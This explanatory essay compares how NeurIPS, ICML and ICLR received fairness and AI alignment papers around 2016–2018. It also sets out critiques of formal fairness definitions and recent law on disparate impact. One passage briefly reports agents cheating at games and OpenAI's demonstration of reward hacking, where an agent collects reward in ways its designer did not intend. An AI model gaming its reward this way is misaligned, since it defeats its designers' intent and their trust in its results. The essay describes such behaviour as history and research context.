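Accepted papers are a biased sample because reviews of rejected papers stayed private. Those reviews could have dismissed alignment papers as science fiction or fairness papers as politics. Evans's slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* list a safety paper, *Trial without Error*, as a NIPS 2017 submission. The paper combined human oversight with a program that learns from that oversight, to prevent catastrophes during training. It did not appear in the conference proceedings, and Saunders, Sastry and colleagues published an extended abstract at a conference on autonomous agents in 2018. The paper's NIPS reviews are not public.

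In *Salon des Refusés* (2016), the programme chairs Isabelle Guyon and Ulrike von Luxburg said that a review process of that size had unavoidably rejected some "hidden gems". They set up an online exhibition of rejected papers, but it included only authors who chose to take part, so it is not a representative sample.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a better source of reviews than NIPS because it also publishes reviews of rejected papers. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 statistics*, ICLR accepted 198 of 490 submissions in 2017 and 337 of 1,013 in 2018. These totals cover all subjects, so they don't show how many fairness or safety papers were accepted.

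The individual records in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models and data, are detailed enough for a proper comparison. They include reviewers' comments and ratings for 2018 submissions and the area chair's reasons for each decision. For example, all three reviewers gave low ratings to a paper on recognising disguised faces at cash machines, and one compared it to a class project. The area chair rejected another paper, on generating images, because it had not shown that its method learned anything more useful than existing methods.

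With such records, a researcher could identify every fairness and safety submission and compare the ratings and reasons for rejection. There would probably be few of either, and some would be hard to classify. *Predict Responsibly* also shows why a single decision would not be enough. The University of Toronto reports that Madras presented the research at ICLR in 2018, and NeurIPS accepted a version later that year. One NeurIPS reviewer thought that fairness in systems that can pass difficult cases to humans was an interesting problem.

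### How much could be chance?

The consistency experiments described in the first section give some idea of how different the record might look with other reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the two committees made different decisions on 23% of the papers. They would have disagreed on about 35% if they had accepted the same number of papers at random, so their agreement was better than chance but closer to chance than to perfect.

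Each committee accepted about 15% of the papers the other rejected and, as in 2014, rejected about half of those the other accepted. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Discussion within a committee can therefore produce agreement without making the decision reliable.

If the four alignment papers at NIPS 2017 were typical, a second set of committees would have rejected about two of them. The chance of accepting all four again would have been about 6%. The second set might also have accepted some alignment papers that the first set rejected, so the total could have gone up or down.

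The difference in how reviewers described the problems is harder to attribute to chance. At least one reviewer called the problem important for nine of the 13 papers, including all seven fairness papers. If you picked nine of the 13 at random, you would include all seven about once in 48 tries. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the two fairness papers from 2016 had five and six reviewers, which gave them more chances to receive such a comment. The papers also differed in quality and clarity, which could have affected how generous reviewers were about the subject.

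## Did reviewers accept fairness more readily than alignment, and why?

There is only weak evidence that reviewers were harsher on alignment papers than on fairness papers. NIPS and ICML accepted more fairness papers, but they did not publish how many submissions on each subject they rejected, so the acceptance rates can't be compared. The difference in the number of accepted papers probably came mostly from more people writing and submitting fairness papers.

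### More papers or better chances?

NIPS accepted 23% of submissions in 2016. If reviewers accepted both subjects at that rate, the 38 fairness papers came from about 165 submissions and the 8 alignment papers from about 35. If researchers submitted only 20 alignment papers, reviewers accepted 40% of them, much more than average. If researchers submitted 80, reviewers accepted 10%. The public record is compatible with all three numbers of alignment submissions.

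According to *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), programme chairs occasionally announce acceptance rates by area when a conference opens. These rates would not have shown whether reviewers accepted fairness papers more readily than alignment papers, because alignment papers were usually listed under broader headings such as reinforcement learning.

ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers, so researchers have studied it more closely than NeurIPS or ICML. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) analysed ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 and sorted those from 2020 by topic. The topics included fairness but not alignment. Fairness papers were identified by words such as "gender", "unfair" and "biased". Because "biased" is also a common statistical term, the category probably included unrelated papers.

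In a much larger study, *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% to 46.0%, depending on the topic. Topic helped to predict decisions even among papers with the same average score. Among 2026 papers that scored about 5 out of 10, acceptance rates typically differed by about six percentage points between two topics.

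A paper's subject can therefore affect how well it does in review, but the study doesn't support the idea that reviewers favour fairness. Papers labelled "Societal/Fairness" in 2024 were among those that did worst, although Xu and colleagues warn that the label may have been ambiguous. They also say that nobody knows whether NeurIPS and ICML have the same pattern. Results from the 2020s are also a poor guide to 2016.

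### A familiar kind of problem

Fairness was easy to add to supervised learning as an extra condition on a standard task. If this mattered, you would expect people from many parts of machine learning to write fairness papers, each starting from a problem they already knew. By 2018, this had largely happened.

Supervised learning also had a larger audience. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that supervised learning still produced almost all of deep learning's economic and social value. Alignment researchers usually needed an agent, an environment for it to act in, and a way to represent what a person wanted.

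However, reinforcement learning was a respected main-track subject too, and alignment researchers could borrow its Atari games and simulated robots, much as fairness researchers borrowed census and court records. Two of the three fairness papers at NIPS 2016 were about learning by trial and error and about word embeddings, rather than about adding a constraint to a classifier. The fit with supervised learning therefore explains the growth of fairness research better than its arrival. It explains why people could write so many fairness papers, but it doesn't show whether reviewers judged them more kindly.

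### Present harm and discrimination law

Fairness researchers could point to defendants whom a program had wrongly rated as likely to reoffend, while alignment researchers mostly warned about systems that did not exist yet. Alignment researchers did have small examples, such as agents that cheated at games, but these harmed nobody. Krakovna reported that by NIPS 2016 OpenAI had used its Universe test environments to demonstrate reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend.

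Fairness researchers could also borrow vocabulary from discrimination law. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, using a rule that hurts one group more even if nobody intended it. Chouldechova's 2017 paper on risk scores and the paper by Lipton and colleagues on hiding people's group membership both used this language in their titles. Alignment researchers had no comparable law to translate into mathematics.

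The published reviews fit this explanation, because reviewers called the problem important much more often for fairness papers. This is the most direct evidence that any of the explanations affected reviewers themselves, but it comes only from accepted papers, so it can't show that reviewers' enthusiasm changed any decisions.

The timing fits this explanation less well. Discrimination law was decades old and computer scientists were studying redlining by 2008, yet in 2012 a NIPS workshop chair still doubted that a fairness workshop would attract an audience. Real harm was evidently not enough to attract interest until machine learning researchers noticed it. ProPublica's 2016 article probably helped them notice, although the FAT/ML workshop was already in its third year.

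### Reviewers and authors from the workshops

FAT/ML could have given authors practice and shown future reviewers what a good fairness paper looked like. Moritz Hardt and the team behind the reductions method, for example, had all taken part in FAT/ML before their main-track fairness papers appeared.

If the workshops trained reviewers, fairness papers should have had more knowledgeable reviewers than alignment papers. The equality-of-opportunity paper had self-described experts among its reviewers and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had none, but two papers are far too few to show a pattern. Such a difference could plausibly have grown, because NIPS recruited many reviewers from among its authors, and more fairness authors would eventually have meant more reviewers who understood fairness. The conference's 2017 keynote and tutorial on bias would have made the subject familiar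 to many others.

This kind of familiarity can matter. Tran and colleagues suggested that reviewers and authors often valued different things as researchers from different backgrounds entered machine learning.

Fairness workshops such as FAT/ML are more likely to have sustained the growth in fairness papers than to have started it. Alignment researchers had workshops too, including Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and Aligned AI. One reviewer wrote in 2016 that the typical NIPS reader did not know about fairness in learning, so FAT/ML had not prepared everyone. Several researchers who wrote the first main-track fairness papers had made their names in theoretical computer science, not at the workshops.

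### Scepticism about superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that AI far more capable than people might destroy humanity. Many machine learning researchers connected alignment with that fear, and some dismissed it in public. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted a line that Ng used for years: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said, "I don't see any realistic path from the stuff we work on today".

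In a 2017 talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng also argued that hype about evil AI distracted people from the real issue, which was that software would take their jobs. According to comments quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Ng pointed out that the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had also criticised the hype about superintelligence.

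The same discussion quotes a milder objection from Ng: "I don't know how to productively work on that". A researcher who felt this way might still welcome a paper that showed how to make progress, as the accepted alignment papers tried to do.

The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. It was sent in May and June 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 responded. Some of them read an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell, a co-author of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and then answered questions about it.

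| Question about Russell's argument | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem | 11% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% |
| | Moderately important | 31% |
| | Important, or among the most important in the field | 39% |
| How valuable is it to work on this now, compared with other problems? | Less or much less valuable | 63% |
| | As valuable | 28% |
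| | More or much more valuable | 8% |

Most respondents thus thought the problem was real but could wait. Someone with that opinion could review a good alignment paper fairly but would have little reason to write one. About half of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12% wanted it to give less, which is hard to reconcile with widespread contempt for the subject. The survey is of limited use for comparing attitudes to the two subjects because Grace and colleagues did not ask the same questions about fairness. Respondents also averaged 8.6 years of experience in the field, compared with 11.1 for people who didn't reply.

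David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, compared academics' suspicion to what you might feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". These accounts suggest that an interest in alignment could harm a researcher's reputation, but neither describes how reviewers treated a particular paper.

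In 2018, however, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, another large conference, accepted Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review*, even though its title named artificial general intelligence (AGI), a subject that sceptics considered speculative. The subject alone therefore did not rule a paper out, but this one was in a separate track for surveys, so its acceptance doesn't show how reviewers would have treated a new method described in the same way.

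### The alignment papers that succeeded

The eight accepted alignment papers fit two explanations quite well: reviewers disliked talk of advanced AI, or they wanted familiar technical problems. Under the first, accepted papers should mostly have avoided such talk, and under the second, they should have looked like ordinary reinforcement learning. All eight used the language of reinforcement learning or the mathematics behind it, and "for AI Safety" was removed from one paper's title.

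Most of the eight alignment papers reported experiments, but NIPS accepted theoretical papers too. The papers all had a precise problem and a result that reviewers could check. The fairness papers did too, so this looks more like a general requirement of the main track than a special barrier for alignment.

Looking only at accepted papers can mislead, because rejected papers may have had the same features. *Trial without Error* was also about reinforcement learning, but apparently was not accepted. Presenting alignment as reinforcement learning may have helped but did not guarantee acceptance.

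### A small field that often published elsewhere

Very few people worked on alignment. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from AI spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes with this aim, but they spent only about $6.6 million in total, and some of that paid for research on strategy and other non-technical work.

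The largest technical group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. That makes about a dozen people, not counting academics such as Russell. By comparison, 5,756 authors submitted papers to NIPS that year. If each of the dozen had submitted one paper, a 23% acceptance rate would have meant about three accepted papers. NIPS accepted one alignment paper in 2016 and four in 2017, so the small number of researchers is enough to explain the low counts without reviewer bias.

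Some of these researchers were also unlikely to submit. AI Impacts noted that MIRI's 2014 research placed little emphasis on deep learning, which many people at NIPS and ICML cared about. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the AI safety community developed and spread its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers.

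Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. Transformer lists the three usual answers, none of which is a complaint about reviewers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger's post on the subject, *Publish or perish* (2023), led to a long argument on LessWrong. One researcher thought that preparing work for a conference could cut some people's useful research by half or more. Others preferred forum comments because they were faster than peer review and everyone could read them. But a commenter who wrote for both journals and forums warned that peer reviewers would quickly demolish some forum posts for repeating work the posters had never heard of. Another blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder,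 for spreading a grudge against academia.

These accounts date from 2023 or later, and people may have had different reasons in 2016. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reached a large audience as a preprint, so alignment researchers could already be widely read without a conference. Fairness researchers also had other outlets, including FAT\* from 2018, but continued to send many papers to NeurIPS and ICML.

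The small number of alignment researchers is the most convincing immediate cause of the gap, but that number also needs explaining. Fairness research began with a small group too, but it attracted people from the rest of machine learning, who could see a present harm and a way to study it with tools they already had. Most potential recruits to alignment thought the problem could wait. Scepticism about superintelligence may therefore have discouraged people from writing alignment papers more than it led reviewers to reject them.

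### What changed after 2018

Alignment has become much more respectable. In a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents chose one of the top two answers when asked how important Russell's problem was, up from 39% in 2016. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% to 57%. Yet respondents still did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. Bengio, whom Ng had cited as a sceptic, became the lead author of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025.

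The field has also grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Saphra told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. But many safety researchers still avoid conferences, now partly because they think AI is advancing too quickly to wait months for a decision.

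Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to compare the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding NeurIPS and ICML 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

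Much of the change from 38 fairness papers and 8 alignment papers to this near equality comes from the definitions. The safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "corrigibility", but also "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "out-of-distribution", which describes data unlike what a program was trained on. The ethics keywords also go well beyond fairness, and include "data privacy", "deepfakes" and "copyright". A better comparison from 2016 to 2018 is the broad count that added adversarial examples to alignment. By that count, safety had already caught up, with about 50 papers to 38 on fairness.

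Two of the twelve conferences specialise in AI ethics and fairness, and they supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the one that specialises in secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied only 112. Safety papers therefore probably outnumbered ethics papers at the general conferences. Roytburg and Miller chart the yearly growth of both kinds of research but give numbers only for the whole period, so their totals don't show when the balance shifted.

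They also found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same camp. If authors in two camps of these sizes chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. The separation is real, but 83.1% may exaggerate it, because about half the authors in the network had written on both subjects and the calculation seems to leave them out or assign each of them to one side. For example, 277 collaborations within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between the two would produce the overall figure and the separate ones for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) without counting a mixed group.

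Another of their measures shows a smaller divide. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are therefore slightly less likely to be connected in this way to one another than to safety researchers.

Conferences may help keep the fields apart. Roytburg and Miller observe that calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, even at the conference they wrote their paper for, which was set up to bring the two together.

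## What did critics say the formal definitions left out?

Critics said the formal definitions ignored what people do with predictions, why groups differ, and who should do something about it. Some statisticians added that error rates are a poor way to check whether a court or a lender holds everyone to the same standard. Many of these critics had written technical fairness papers themselves, and the statisticians' criticism began partly as a tutorial at ICML 2018.

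### What judges do with a risk score

Computer scientists learn abstraction, which means describing a program by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Abstraction makes software easy to reuse, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that it also leads fairness researchers into five traps, because fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process, not of the software inside it.

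The framing trap is to model only part of the system that has to be fair. In court, a judge sees the risk score and then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose a program recommends jail for 20 of every 100 defendants who would not reoffend, in each of two groups, so its false positive rates are equal. If the judge overrules half of these recommendations in one group and a tenth in the other, 10 of every 100 such defendants in the first group and 18 in the second go to jail. The court's decisions then fail the fairness condition that the program satisfies.

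The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence, and their habits may change as they get used to it. Defendants may lie when asked on a questionnaire how many of their friends have been arrested. A score can also change the purpose of sentencing, since judges may give more weight to dangerousness and less to rehabilitation when only dangerousness is scored.

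The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. If the goal is to jail fewer people before trial, a state could release most people charged with non-violent crimes. A researcher who starts with a risk score may spend years improving it without comparing it with that policy.

Selbst and colleagues accepted that nobody can model an entire court. They asked researchers to include at least one social element, such as how judges respond to the score, and to run pilot studies before a tool is widely used. Checking the score by itself is still useful, because if its errors are unequal, a judge who follows it faithfully will make unequal errors.

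### Reusing one definition everywhere

The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions don't hold. Selbst and colleagues described the reductions method from ICML 2018, which can add a fairness condition to almost any classifier, as "a stand-out example of abstract and portable design", and they meant this partly as criticism. When hiring software wrongly rejects a good candidate, that person loses the chance of a job, while wrongly shortlisting a weak one gives the employer an extra interview to conduct. In a court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. A developer who moves code from one setting to the other has to decide again which errors matter most.

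The formalism trap is to think that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Under American law, an employer may fire a person for a legitimate reason but not because of their race. A definition based only on who lost their job doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The legal test for disparate impact also involves more than comparing selection rates. US agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The employer can then argue that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can respond that the employer refused to use an equally effective method that discriminates less. An influential 2015 paper turned the four-fifths rule into a mathematical definition of disparate impact but left out the employer's defense and the worker's response. Two of Selbst's co-authors, Sorelle Friedler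 and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write that paper.

Selbst and colleagues thought that different definitions could solve different people's problems, and they did not want researchers to abandon mathematics. They worried mainly that researchers would redefine fairness as a problem a computer can solve and then declare it solved.

### Unequal errors from equal standards

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, objected to the definitions on statistical grounds. They argued that courts and lenders should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. This generally produces different error rates in different groups.

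Suppose a court jails everyone with more than a 25% chance of reoffending, and its estimates are exactly right. There are 100 defendants in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk (released) | 50 | 70 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk (released) | 15 | 10 |
| Defendants with a 60% risk (jailed) | 35 | 20 |
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 71 | 79 |
| Those among them whom the court jails | 14 | 8 |
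| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |

The court treats equally risky people identically, but the false positive rate is twice as high in Group 1. The coin example in the section on risk scores works the same way.

The court's decision changes at a risk of 25%, called the margin, which here is the same for everyone. Error rates average over many people far from the margin, such as those with a 60% risk, so they depend on how many such people each group contains as well as on the court's standard. Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

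The court could make the rates equal by also jailing the ten people in Group 2 with a 20% risk. Eight of them would not have reoffended, so Group 2's false positive rate would rise to 16 out of 79, or 20%. But people with the same risk in Group 1 would still go free, so the court would be matching the error rates by using a different standard for each group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in the COMPAS data from Broward County. Police rearrested 21% of black defendants for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed a risk threshold of 25%, meaning that society is willing to jail four people to prevent one violent crime. The best thresholds that equalised false positive rates were 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its argument only makes sense this way round.) A white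 defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail while a black defendant with a 30% risk went home. Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that this could hurt both groups, since people who commit violent crimes often live in the same community as their victims.

They also questioned Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal error rates encourage decision makers to collect better data on disadvantaged groups. That argument assumes that a group with more errors has worse predictions. One measure of prediction quality is how often a person who reoffended has a higher score than a person who didn't. In Broward County, this happened 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% for white ones, so the predictions were about equally good even though the false positive rates were far apart. A court could also have equalised the rates by discarding information about black defendants until their figure fell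 to 57%, barely better than chance, but then which black defendants it jailed would have depended mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticised other definitions. Deleting the protected attribute can be unfair to women, who reoffend less often than men with similar records. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who took the scores at face value would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for men and women, with its supreme court's approval. Calibrated scores can also hide discrimination, for example if a bank judges applicants only by neighbourhood and so refuses many reliable black borrowers.

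Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to causal definitions and to college admissions in a longer version of the paper. They proved that if a college wants students who are both well prepared and diverse, several popular definitions would almost always leave it with a class less prepared and less diverse than it could have had by pursuing those goals directly. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

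### How convincing is the single-threshold argument?

The argument shows that unequal error rates don't prove that a decision maker used unequal standards. It is less convincing as a case for always using one threshold, because whether two people are "equally risky" depends on the information used to judge them. A bank that knows people's incomes will rank them differently from a bank that knows only their neighbourhoods. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, makes the related point about the law that model builders must make many choices, although people often talk as if every prediction problem had one correct solution and group fairness were a departure from it.

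Better predictions can reduce the problem. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from applying a single threshold to people's true probabilities. It proves that, on well-behaved data and within a margin of error, more accurate classifiers depart less. This also holds within each group, so improving predictions for a badly served group brings its members closer to being judged by that threshold.

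Corbett-Davies and Goel recognised other limits. They noted that arrest records can overstate black defendants' risk, and suggested predicting violent offences, for which this bias is probably smaller. They also accepted that one threshold for everyone isn't always best. A lender might use different standards to spread wealth more evenly in the long run, and a college might do so because all its students benefit from a diverse class. Jailing someone may do more harm in some communities than in others.

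Ordinary people don't seem to equate fairness with equal statistics either. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a hypothetical medical decision, varying how well the model worked for each group and how much training data was available. People's judgements depended partly on what they believed had caused the differences between groups. The study was small and covered only one case, but it suggests companies can't assume the public will accept equal rates as proof of fairness.

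### A test for double standards

In 2025, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, who helped write the longer paper, proposed a way to detect unequal standards despite infra-marginality. Pandya (2026) explains the test in *In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination*. It applies when someone selects people by predicting their success and can later see how those selected turned out.

Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another, and that 80% of borrowers in the first group and 90% in the second repay. The repayment rates alone don't prove that the bank held the second group to a higher standard, because that group may simply contain more very safe borrowers. But if it did, a bank with one threshold for both groups should also have approved a larger share of the second group. Since the bank approved a smaller share, it must have set a higher threshold for that group.

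The test therefore finds a double standard whenever a group has a lower selection rate but a higher success rate. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. An employer could apply the test to hiring with records it probably already keeps. Unlike calculating a true positive rate, the test doesn't require knowing how rejected people would have done.

It does need one assumption, the monotone likelihood ratio property. This means that the ratio of one group's members to the other's at each chance of success must either always rise or always fall as that chance increases. The court example satisfies this because the ratio of Group 1 to Group 2 rises from 0.7 at 10% risk to 1.5 at 20% and 1.75 at 60%.

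The same example shows that the test can miss discrimination. When the court used two standards to equalise the false positive rates, it released 65% of Group 1 and 70% of Group 2. Of those released, 88% in Group 1 and 90% in Group 2 stayed out of trouble. The test would not have detected the double standard, because the court released a larger share of Group 2 even though that group faced the stricter standard. Biased records of success, such as prejudiced managers' ratings, can also hide discrimination. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't show that a decision maker treated the groups fairly, though a positive result is useful evidence that they didn't.

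### Injustice beyond the algorithm

Selbst and colleagues complained that the definitions captured too little of discrimination law. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, thought that they also shared many of that law's weaknesses. Hoffmann drew on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that American courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of particular people. Victims had to trace their harm to someone blameworthy, and the law did not address the social conditions that contributed to it. In Hoffmann's view, fairness researchers often replace the "bad actor" with a bad dataset or algorithm. Companies do something similar when they blame biased software on their programmers' blind spots and send the programmers to a few training seminars.

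Hoffmann also drew on Kimberlé Crenshaw's research on discrimination cases brought by black women. Courts compared these women with black men to look for racism and with white women to look for sexism, so they could miss discrimination against black women in particular. The work on fairness gerrymandering addresses the statistical side of this problem by checking combinations of attributes. But Hoffmann's broader objection was that researchers who study only how people are disadvantaged can overlook the hierarchy that gives other people their advantages. Hoffmann also thought the debate focused too much on a limited set of goods, such as rights, opportunities and wealth.

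The best reply is that a lender can change its software to stop refusing reliable borrowers, even though this won't end segregation. Identifying a particular fault also shows who has to fix it. Hoffmann is right that the wider causes would remain, but that is a reason to do more than fix the fault.

Ben Green and Lily Hu argued in 2018 that mathematical definitions overlook what fairness means in context and in philosophical debate. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) based a fuller argument on the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory in political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and try to bring the real one closer to it, while non-ideal theorists start with an actual injustice, look for its causes, and ask who can and should address it.

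Fazelpour and Lipton thought that most fairness papers were small exercises in ideal theory. A researcher picks a kind of equality you would expect in a fair world, measures how far a program is from it, and changes the program to close the gap. But equal gaps can have very different causes. American universities admit disproportionately many Asian students compared with white ones, and disproportionately few black students. Both differences violate demographic parity, and a formula that ignores history treats them alike, even though the first arose despite discrimination against Asian people and the second arose because of discrimination against black people.

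Comparing groups can also miss injustice. If a judge denies parole to everyone without considering their cases, all groups get the same treatment, but many prisoners have a legitimate complaint. And a measured gap doesn't show who is responsible for it. If unfair schooling leaves fewer women qualified for a job, someone still has to decide how much of the gap the employer should correct.

This perspective makes the impossibility results less discouraging. Fazelpour and Lipton pointed out that a lender or a court controls only its own predictions. It is not very surprising that one decision maker can't remove every inequality a whole society produced.

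The critics' own approach is harder to use than a formal definition because it requires knowing what causes an injustice and what a proposed remedy would do. They admitted that getting this knowledge takes a lot of expertise and many value judgements. People could argue for years about what causes a difference in university admissions, for example, whereas a regulator can check an error rate in an afternoon.

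### The case for formal definitions

Formal definitions make disagreements easier to see. In the COMPAS dispute, they helped shift the argument from whether the score was biased to which errors mattered more.

Formal definitions also make audits like ProPublica's possible, and they can hold a decision maker to a commitment. If a bank promises to keep a gap between groups below five percentage points, an outsider can show that it has broken the promise. This is very hard to do if the bank has promised only to consider the social context.

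The critics also relied on formal reasoning. Corbett-Davies and Goel argued using probability distributions and thresholds, and the test for double standards is a mathematical criterion that rests on an assumption. Fazelpour and Lipton considered many existing measures useful for finding inequalities that need investigation.

Hardt and colleagues had recommended a similar use of their definitions in 2016. Dwork and colleagues had admitted that their measure of similarity was hard to justify, and Liu and colleagues had proved that fairness rules could do harm. Selbst and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers knew what their formulas left out, and called most individual papers "excellent on their own terms". The criticism is therefore more about what the field rewarded and how other people used the results than about what these researchers failed to notice.

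The definitions were sometimes used carelessly. The hiring company Pymetrics claimed that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias", but Fazelpour and Lipton noted that it had used only demographic parity. They thought researchers were partly to blame, because papers often called a classifier "fair" once it satisfied an equation. Lawmakers could make the same mistake. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. The bill, which never passed, would have made one disputed definition law.

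### More law and social science

FAccT, the dedicated fairness conference, changed in the direction the critics wanted. Laufer and colleagues examined 224 papers from its first four years, 2018 to 2021. They classified about 61% as science and engineering and 30% as humanities, social sciences or arts, with some papers in more than one category. About 11% involved philosophy and 10% law.

They also used software that sorts papers into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Papers on law, social science and ethics became more common over the four years, and by 2021 there were enough to make this one of the most prominent topics of the whole period, although machine learning and fairness still dominated. Accountability became more prominent every year.

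Fairness was a subject of 69% of the papers, and most of those studied unequal outcomes between groups. Few dealt with fair procedures, which Selbst and colleagues considered central to the law. Research on accountability mostly proposed audits and industry standards, with little on regulation or how to enforce it.

Laufer and colleagues also mapped which papers cited one another and found several large clusters. The most cited paper in the cluster on fairness and machine learning was the 2016 equality-of-opportunity paper, and the most cited in the cluster on social science, ethics and accountability was by Selbst and colleagues. The critics had therefore built a large literature of their own alongside the technical one. People connected with the conference gave it an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines. They rated the effect of reviewers' varied backgrounds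 on the quality of peer review lower, at 3.11.

### The definitions in law and regulation today

Regulators now expect companies to examine how AI systems treat different groups, but they rarely specify a definition of fairness. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how well those systems perform for the specific groups they are meant to be used on. New York City has more detailed rules for bias audits of automated hiring tools. International standards offer advice but also recognise no universal definition of fairness.

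Barr and colleagues therefore made a flowchart that uses twelve criteria to help people choose a measure for their situation. This is a modest answer to the portability trap, because it makes developers think about the setting first but still leads them to a formula.

The US government is cutting back its use of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that inspired some of the definitions. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue that this doctrine is the main legal tool for dealing with unequal results from AI, because a program has no intentions and can produce racial disparities without using race. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026, government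 lawyers concluded that the main federal law against discrimination in lending doesn't cover disparate impact.

Banks and colleagues see a longer-lasting threat in the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution requires the government to be colour-blind. They argue that a program can produce racial disparities without anyone considering race, but a person who notices the disparities and chooses a different model to reduce them has considered it. The Court's reasoning could therefore endanger attempts to fix the disparities while leaving the disparities themselves alone. Many of the methods from 2016 to 2018 depend on such attempts. Separate thresholds for each racial group are probably the most vulnerable, because they use race openly in each decision.

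*Race-Aware Algorithms* defends some of the other methods. It argues that removing a feature that causes bias often just clears away an arbitrary obstacle, and so shouldn't have to meet the strict legal standards for affirmative action.

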